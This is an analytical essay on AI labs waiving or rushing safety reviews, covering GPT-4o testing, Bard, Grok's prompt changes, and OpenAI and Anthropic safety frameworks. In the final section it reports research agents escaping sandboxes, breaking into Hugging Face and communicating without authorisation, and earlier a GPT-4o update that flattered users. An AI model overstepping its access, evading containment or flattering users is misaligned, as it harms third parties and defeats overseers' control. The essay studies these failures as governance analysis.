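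Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's approval is a separate question. Thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought that leaving the board out was "not crazy". The board's rules applied above a threshold of capability, and the board had already reviewed the model on which Turbo was based. Nobody has linked any harm to the missing review. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that if the allegation was true, OpenAI's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He seems right, because a company can survive a mistaken waiver, but if its chief executive can make one up, nobody further down can tell which checks are still in force.

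OpenAI's directors had already had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell them about the unapproved test in India. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. They fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him then left OpenAI's board.

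### Google's experiments

ChatGPT's success alarmed Google, which had similar technology but had been slow to release it. In January 2023 the New York Times reported, citing an internal presentation, that Google had set up a "Green Lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of AI products and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The Green Lane was an urgent procedure like the Pentagon's, but Google created it in response to a competitor's product.

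Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. A few weeks later the Times and Bloomberg reported that two of the company's reviewers had written a risk assessment recommending against the launch. According to the Times's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment.

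That last argument matters more than the dispute over the wording. The reviewers' opinion on whether to launch would apparently have counted if Bard had been an ordinary product, but because Google called it an experiment, they had to write a document without being able to influence the decision. Google did treat Bard as an experiment in some ways, with a waiting list, warnings about errors and limits on conversation length. These measures reduced the number of people exposed at first, but they could not make the answers more accurate.

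Employees told Bloomberg that Bard had given advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and advice on scuba diving that could kill. No one is known to have followed this advice. The reviewers recommended stopping the launch, which would have prevented any harm Bard did. But a delay of a few months would not have stopped Bard from making things up, since every chatbot did so at the time, and many of its users would have gone to ChatGPT and got wrong answers there.

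Google used the same label two years later, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. It did so without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. When the executive said this, anyone could already use the model for free. Google published the card about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts complained that it contained little detail. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking an international promise on AI safety, and Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

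Google released the model without publishing a model card, though it says it did the testing. No harm followed that a model card would have prevented, but outsiders had to rely on Google's word about the tests during the weeks when people were first adopting the model.

OpenAI made a related argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. CyberScoop reports that the company cited an earlier statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Prioritising by power is sensible when rationing tests for catastrophic risks, but it makes less sense for ordinary faults, because a weaker model can easily be worse than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests or protecting data.

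### One week for GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI announced a programme to test its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. The first major opportunity to use the programme was GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. Testers compressed the work into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process", one person told the Post. Fortune (2024) reported that testing took nine days.

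A member of the testing team confirmed the one-week figure but said it had been enough time to complete the tests. OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners". The team had rehearsed, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the advisory group examining the results that it would have little time. In April, Murati and other leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. That way, OpenAI could keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result.

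In an account published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI has also said that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to versions of the model for several months before launch. This is compatible with the Post's story, because the outside testers tried unfinished versions, while the testing squeezed into one week was of the model OpenAI intended to release.

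Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. In results published that August, OpenAI rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and low in every other category. More time would probably not have changed the decision. The same schedule would have been much more dangerous for a model near the limit, because an ambiguous result takes time to investigate. The team member said they told each other afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

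The most serious harm that people have attributed to GPT-4o is suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and cited the rushed testing. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had urged him many times to seek help. An extra month of tests on weapons and hacking would not have shown how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over several months. That required a different test, which OpenAI could have run without delaying the launch if it had started early enough.

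Short tests became more common for a while. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relates an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 had received six months, and quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting "more cautious, not less". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible for tests that a computer can score. But one of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a week-long test would have missed those.

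### The update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version praised terrible ideas, agreed with angry users and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI published a frank explanation a week later.

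Developers refine a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An honest answer might score 8 on the original measure and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the original measure alone, but if the two scores count equally, the flattering answer averages 7.5 and the honest one 6.5. OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the original measure in roughly this way.

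The update went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, although researchers had been measuring it in language models for years. Managers weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

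The user trial could not have caught this fault, because people like being flattered. CrowdStrike's tests similarly missed a fault because they used a wildcard in the field that mattered. Only the testers picked up the problem, and they had no power to stop the launch. It is understandable that their vague unease carried less weight than data from thousands of users. But if their doubts had been enough to force a few days of investigation, somebody would very likely have worked out what felt wrong, as ordinary users did over a weekend.

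OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the night of 27 April as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Nobody knows how much harm the update did in the meantime. Most users presumably received some undeserved praise, but a few were probably in crisis when they used it.

OpenAI did not properly announce the April update at first because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. On paper, these changes closed the gap that had let the April update through.

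In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A committee of the nonprofit's board is also supposed to be able to halt releases, though Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, questions how effective that power is.

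### Grok's instructions

Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions, along with each question. xAI can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so the prompt is a fast channel like the one CrowdStrike used for its content files.

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it did not name, had circumvented its code review and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. In February, an employee had also changed the prompt without asking anyone, to make Grok ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

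An honest reviewer would almost certainly have stopped the May change to Grok's prompt, because the fault was written in plain English. The February incident had already shown that one person could change the prompt alone. After the May change, xAI promised to block unreviewed changes, publish Grok's prompts for public inspection, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had brought back old instructions, including ones not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok replied to extremist posts in an extremist tone. The faulty code was live for 16 hours.

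xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed this update. A reviewer who only read the lines might well have approved them, since each sounds fairly harmless on its own. A test would have been much more reliable. After the failure, xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by removing instructions and watching how the answers changed, and they could have run the new version on a few hundred hostile posts beforehand in the same way.

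The promised controls did little good in July. Outsiders could see in the published prompts an instruction, added days earlier, that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, but they could not block it. Round-the-clock monitoring should have caught the posts within minutes. Either the monitoring team was not yet working properly, or it had no authority to switch Grok off.

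## What frontier AI developers' safety policies allow in urgent cases

OpenAI's executives quarrelled over GPT-4 Turbo partly because they disagreed about who could excuse a model from review. A developer can settle that question in a written policy long before a launch. Most frontier AI developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards.

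OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both leave room for exceptions. But neither has an ordinary waiver procedure, in which a team asks to skip a particular test for a particular product and gets permission that expires on a set date. The room comes from four kinds of clause:

| Kind of clause | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
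|---|---|---|
| Faster response to a new danger | Urgent review by an advisory group | No general emergency procedure |
| Decisions without the advisers' agreement | Leadership can decide without the group | Two executives decide, then tell the board |
| Lower safeguards because of competitors | Allowed on three conditions | Needs approval from the board and a trust |
| Work outside the policy's scope | Updates unlikely to reach a new level of danger | Internal models that Anthropic has not judged much riskier |

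Both policies cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Neither covers a chatbot that flatters its users or gives bad advice on scuba diving, so a company can rush the review of such faults without breaching its safety framework.

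### Urgent dangers and urgent products

The "Fast-track" clause in OpenAI's framework is for responding to urgent risks rather than launching models faster. It covers rare cases in which a risk of severe harm "rapidly develops", for example because the company learns something new about a model's safety. OpenAI can then ask its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, to deal with the report urgently. The group's chair also works with the company's leaders on any immediate response.

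OpenAI's fast track is meant to get a warning to the right people sooner, whereas Google's Green Lane and the Pentagon's urgent procedures were meant to speed up the release of products and equipment. The fast track doesn't exempt a model from any test, and a manager can't properly use it to beat a competitor's launch date.

The clause has no deadline, though, and no list of possible responses, such as withdrawing a model or limiting who can use it. The first version of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic (2023), was much more specific. If a model already in use turned out to be more dangerous than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add the minimum safeguards needed to continue. If a model passed the next danger level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to it, and the chief executive and the head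 of information security would help decide whether to delete it.

OpenAI also gave "safety drills" a lower priority in this version of its framework, in favour of continuous adversarial testing. Such testing can find weaknesses in a model, but it doesn't show whether the right people will respond to an emergency at night. Few of Cloudflare's engineers had practised their emergency procedure before they needed it in 2019.

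Anthropic's 2023 policy had an emergency clause that allowed the company to relax its own rules. The example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

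This resembles the argument for the Nimrod's wartime refuelling system, that waiting may be more dangerous than skipping a check. The conditions were stricter than any the engineers had to meet in 1982. But they required only consulting a government, not getting its permission, and much of the evidence about a rogue state's project would presumably be secret. The clause also had no provision for restoring the restrictions afterwards.

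Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy has no such clause. Anthropic has less need of one because it no longer makes an unconditional promise to hold back a model until the risks are acceptably low.

### Deciding without the advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

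OpenAI adds that its leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, explaining that the group cannot "filibuster". This explanation suggests that the permission is only meant to stop the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. But the framework doesn't limit the permission to cases of delay, so it could also be read as letting leaders decide without asking the group at all.

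There is a reasonable case for letting OpenAI's chief executive proceed without the advisory group. If the group could delay a decision forever, it would have a veto without taking responsibility for the result, which is Clare's complaint about Pentagon officials. Someone has to accept the residual risk, and the Pentagon likewise reserves high risks for a senior official. It also matters that the power is in writing, because a chief executive who wants to use it doesn't need to claim that the lawyers have approved it.

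But leaders can use the power without giving a reason or telling the board at the time. A committee of the board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them, but only if the directors find out. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but if the group took no part, there would be no recommendation to summarise. Requiring leaders to notify the committee the same day would close most of this gap without delaying an urgent decision.

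Leaders who use this power to act alone must still follow the safeguard rules in OpenAI's framework. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development. But leaders who act alone are the only people judging whether the safeguards are adequate. The Columbia investigators wanted to keep that kind of judgement away from whoever was responsible for the schedule.

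Anthropic gives the equivalent decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They approve a Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of the company's models, and decide whether its reasoning is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, so these bodies usually learn of the decision after it has been made.

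Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report. By July, Anthropic promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people who had helped write the report. Over the same months, it strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust demand an external review and requiring the trust to approve the reviewers. On balance, these changes are probably an improvement, if the trust uses its power.

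### When a competitor goes first

Suppose another company releases a model that can help people to make biological weapons, with hardly any safeguards. Anyone who wants such help can now get it there. OpenAI's own safeguards then protect the public less than before, but still cost as much to run. In this situation OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements, once it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor has done, on three conditions:

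1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and shares information to support this claim.

The best part of OpenAI's clause is the public acknowledgement. If OpenAI follows the clause, outsiders will at least know that it has lowered its standards and be able to argue about the decision.

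The other two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose the competitor's model helps 100 dangerous people a year. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, perhaps only three more would get help, because most of the people who misused its model could have used the competitor's instead. OpenAI could fairly call a 3 percent increase small. But if five companies did the same, and each helped a different three people, the total would rise by 15 percent without any company breaking the condition.

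The third condition also sets a low bar, because OpenAI's safeguards only have to stay ahead of the competitor's. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 out of 100 dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 20, OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping 21. The first condition should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves.

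Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2023 footnote, where it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that other companies' models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low.

The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its main argument is that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a further justification.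 The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The Nimrod case supports the second argument. The aircraft's project team rated the duct fire "Tolerable" when an honest rating would have meant more work. If a rule punishes people for reporting a danger, they will report less, at least when they badly want to continue. But instead of weakening the rule, Anthropic could have let someone with nothing to lose from a pause make the judgement.

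Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse for going ahead. If comparisons with other companies' risks play a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI does not require its board to approve the equivalent decision in advance. However, someone at Anthropic must still judge whether the comparisons played a "major" role, and a chief executive in a hurry would have reason to say they didn't.

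Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Both promises depend on strong evidence about other companies' secret projects, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

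### Updates and models outside the rules

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes to how people can use an existing model. It also includes AI agents that are a large advance in capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them.

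OpenAI's policy covers a small update only if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is sensible for most updates, since a company that releases one every few weeks can't repeat months of biology tests each time. But the exemption is slightly circular, because OpenAI may need to test an update to find out whether it is more capable than expected. CrowdStrike similarly assumed that content files were too harmless to need staged release. OpenAI's advisory group settles ambiguous cases, which helps if someone notices the ambiguity and refers the case to the group.

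OpenAI published this version of the framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The framework probably would not have applied to that update, because the update made the model more agreeable without giving it new skills in biology, hacking or AI research, the three areas that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from that list, the one area in which it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk. It argued that persuasion risks needed broader solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it moved them to other policies.

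Even covered models can now go through a shorter evaluation than before. Each goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, happens only if the advisory group wants more evidence, and the group tries to keep any such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI says it takes this approach because releases have become more frequent. This is a reasonable way to ration experts' time, provided that the automated tests detect the models that need a closer look.

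The rules for internal deployment, meaning use by a developer's own staff or systems, depend on the type of danger. Before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model acting on its own. For a model with High biological risk, it requires security controls against theft, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. The distinction makes sense because a company's staff are much less likely than the public to include a bioterrorist, while a model skilled at hacking could do damage from inside the company.

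Axios reported that when OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. In November, OpenAI described a review that would take place before a model moves from research to use by staff. The 2025 framework leaves that stage largely to case-by-case judgement.

### Reporting an exception afterwards

Anthropic describes its safeguards in its Risk Reports and promises either to keep to those descriptions or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report. The company can therefore depart from a published safeguard without outside permission and explain itself afterwards.

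Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a deviation began the day after the date one report covers, readers might not learn of it for about seven months, until the next report came out.

Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. It contrasts these with temporary changes, which it does not define or limit. The Nimrod's temporary refuelling system lasted seven years. Even a generous maximum length for temporary deviations would remove most of this problem.

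Reporting afterwards is still far better than not reporting. In October 2024, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates, the company listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed a test of how well models can work alone without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
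- It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that the policy described.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is plausible, at least for the three-day delay. It then extended the policy's interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement.

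These changes may well have produced better tests, but the sequence is uncomfortably close to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. The main difference is that Anthropic published the departures and the new rule, so outsiders could object.

A company that can rewrite its policy quickly has little need for waivers. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, including five between February and July 2026. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. This gives the public no time to comment before a change applies. However, some changes have tightened the rules, and a fixed policy would soon be outdated in a field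 that moves this fast.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public argument about whether a developer missed a deadline in its own safety framework concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of the policy takes effect, and staff begin using an early version of the model |
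| March | Some outside partners are probably already using it |
| 2 April | Anthropic publishes version 3.1 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its analysis of the risks |

Before giving staff wide access to the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it had never arranged such a review before. A day is very short, though, and the company later acknowledged, in a passage that critics quoted, that it had not known how risky the model was when staff began to use it.

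The dispute is about what Anthropic had to publish and when. *LessWrong* readers and others noticed the gap between February and April, and one of them set out the case in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, basing it on two rules in version 3.0.

One rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks after determining that a model used only by its staff could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published one 42 days after internal use began. This was 12 days late if Anthropic made the determination on the first day, but on time if it did so after about 8 March. The policy set no deadline for the determination, so Anthropic could in principle delay the start of the 30 days indefinitely.

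Anthropic may also have thought that the rule did not apply. It rated the risk of the model acting against its developers' interests as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The policy did not define "significant", so a small increase in a very low risk may or may not count. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and its answer was that Anthropic had probably broken the rule. The critic disagreed with parts of the reasoning and called the question unclear, which seems right.

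The other rule required Anthropic to publish a discussion, with no 30-day grace period, when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Several large companies had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's launch partners included Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, whose software runs on a huge number of computers. The critic thought this was probably a violation, because if access for about 40 more organisations in April counted as public, it is hard to see why access for these companies would not.

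A reader objected that "public" means that members of the public can use the model, and they could not. This is the word's ordinary meaning, and on that reading Anthropic published its discussion voluntarily. Others replied that Anthropic had cited the rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing the analysis. The system card doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic writes in one place that it decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" and in another that "the model has not been released".

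The objection about ordinary meaning is a little stronger than the critic allowed, but a rule that doesn't cover early access given to some of the world's largest software companies has a serious gap. Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India showed a similar problem, because people outside a company can encounter a model long before anyone says it has launched.

Anthropic has since revised the wording, though it fixed only some of the problems that the critic had identified:

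| Problem in version 3.0 | Wording in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| No definition of public deployment | Still none |
| No deadline for judging an internal model's risk | Still none |
| Unclear which risks count for internal models | Misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong goals) and automated research |
| Unclear meaning of "significant" risks | Risks must "significantly exceed" those of models already analysed in public |

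The last change makes the comparison clearer but also lets the standard drift. Suppose each new model is 10 percent riskier than the last, and Anthropic never considers a 10 percent increase significant. After seven models, the risk will have almost doubled (1.1⁷ is about 1.95) without triggering the rule. The regular Risk Reports offer some protection because they require Anthropic to assess the total remaining risk as well as the change since the last model.

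Earlier publication would probably not have made Mythos Preview safer. The 30-day rule lets staff use a model before the company publishes anything, so it could not stop a dangerous model from going into use. Publishing earlier might have given the partners and the public a few more weeks to question Anthropic's reasoning. The critic cared less about the delay than about whether Anthropic could follow a simple checklist, and argued that a company that follows easy rules is more likely to follow hard ones. This concern is fair, but one ambiguous deadline is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave when a rule required it to stop.

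### Other developers

Other companies' policies also depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month based its danger thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Under that test, Meta's model could fall below the threshold because a competitor's model had the same ability, without Meta having to announce lower standards. OpenAI's three conditions are stricter than either company's provisions.

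Microsoft's 2025 framework left the final decision on a high-risk model to executives or their delegates, after staff had argued that its benefits outweighed the residual risk. xAI's August 2025 framework was closer to OpenAI's fast track. It provided for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. None of these four texts set out a procedure for exempting an urgent product from testing, so an executive who wanted an exemption would have to interpret the policy generously, change it or ignore it.

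### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large frontier AI developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can still change its framework quickly, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

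The law applies to whichever document the company designates. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also uses to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. So if Anthropic did miss its deadline for Mythos Preview, it broke its own policy but not necessarily the law.

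The division has some advantages. Companies may make more ambitious promises if a missed deadline doesn't automatically lead to a fine. OpenAI's legal document also covers smaller disasters than its voluntary one does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. And SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so even a voluntary promise has some legal weight. But readers who see a strict rule in one document may wrongly assume that a regulator can enforce it.

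OpenAI's legal framework requires further safeguards before the company can deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. This should limit how far OpenAI could lower its standards in response to a competitor. But OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable, based on what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and neither SB 53 nor the European code requires an outside body to approve each model before release.

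Internal deployment is the largest gap. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But they don't have to publish the law's required report on a new model until they make the model available to others. OpenAI says its legal framework covers models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. Most of its danger levels for loss of human control are still "exploratory".

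The European code has a similar limit. Companies that sign it assess risks throughout a model's development, but they must give the EU's AI Office a full report only when they put the model on the European market. In urgent cases, a company acting in good faith can deliver that report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one first. Unlike most of the exceptions in the companies' own policies, this one has a fixed end date and requires a substitute for the missing report. It doesn't help with a model used only by the developer's staff, because such a model may never reach the market.

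## OpenAI's research models before release review

In July 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into another company's systems. A release review could not have prevented this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. The company's 2025 policy required most safeguards at deployment, and required them during development only for models at the "Critical" level of danger.

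Research was therefore largely exempt from the checks that OpenAI's products had to pass, although nobody had issued a waiver. Models did run in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers with restricted network access), and security staff watched for unusual activity. But apparently nobody outside a project had to agree that a run was safe before it started. OpenAI filled much of this gap later in 2026, mostly after incidents.

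### Six weeks of warnings

Between 8 and 13 July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. An internal research model drove most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had described a separate case the day before it disclosed its part in this one. In that case, a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

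OpenAI runs cybersecurity tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. For these tests it had switched off the safeguards used in its public products, because they would have prevented the model from attempting attacks and OpenAI from measuring how good it was at them. This testing was part of the standard review, and it created the kind of danger that the review was supposed to measure.

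This was a good reason to stop blocking the model, but not to stop monitoring it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the company could probably have left them running in a mode that alerted staff without interfering with the test.

Staff also had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

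| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp how significant the agents' behaviour was |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had knocked out an internal service | Security staff closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
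| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because staff had found the right test and still let it continue. It is also easy to understand, because an agent that attacks things during a hacking test appears to be doing its assigned task. In July, the agents found another way out only a day after testing resumed.

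According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The label matters because a security engineer will look for the vulnerability to fix, while someone studying the model will ask why it keeps trying to find ways in.

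Even without knowing anything about hacking, an independent reviewer might have noticed that the test gave agents no acceptable way to stop, although no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

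A review at the end of training might have helped too. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. But its investigators had used what they knew about the incident to improve their monitoring tools, so a review at the time might have found less.

### Two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The evidence was preliminary, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. If it held up, the 2025 policy would require safeguards during Astra's development. But a company learns that a model has reached the Critical level by testing it, so the requirement takes effect only after the model has developed the dangerous ability.

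OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company put its largest planned run on hold and did not say when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must halt a process if they can't show within 30 minutes that a security alert about it is a false alarm. Applied honestly, that rule would have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alert was real.

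The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of chips, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to look for work that doesn't need monitoring.

In September OpenAI added a check before staff could use Astra widely. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called it a mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The model had to pass tests of whether it stays within its developers' intentions. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

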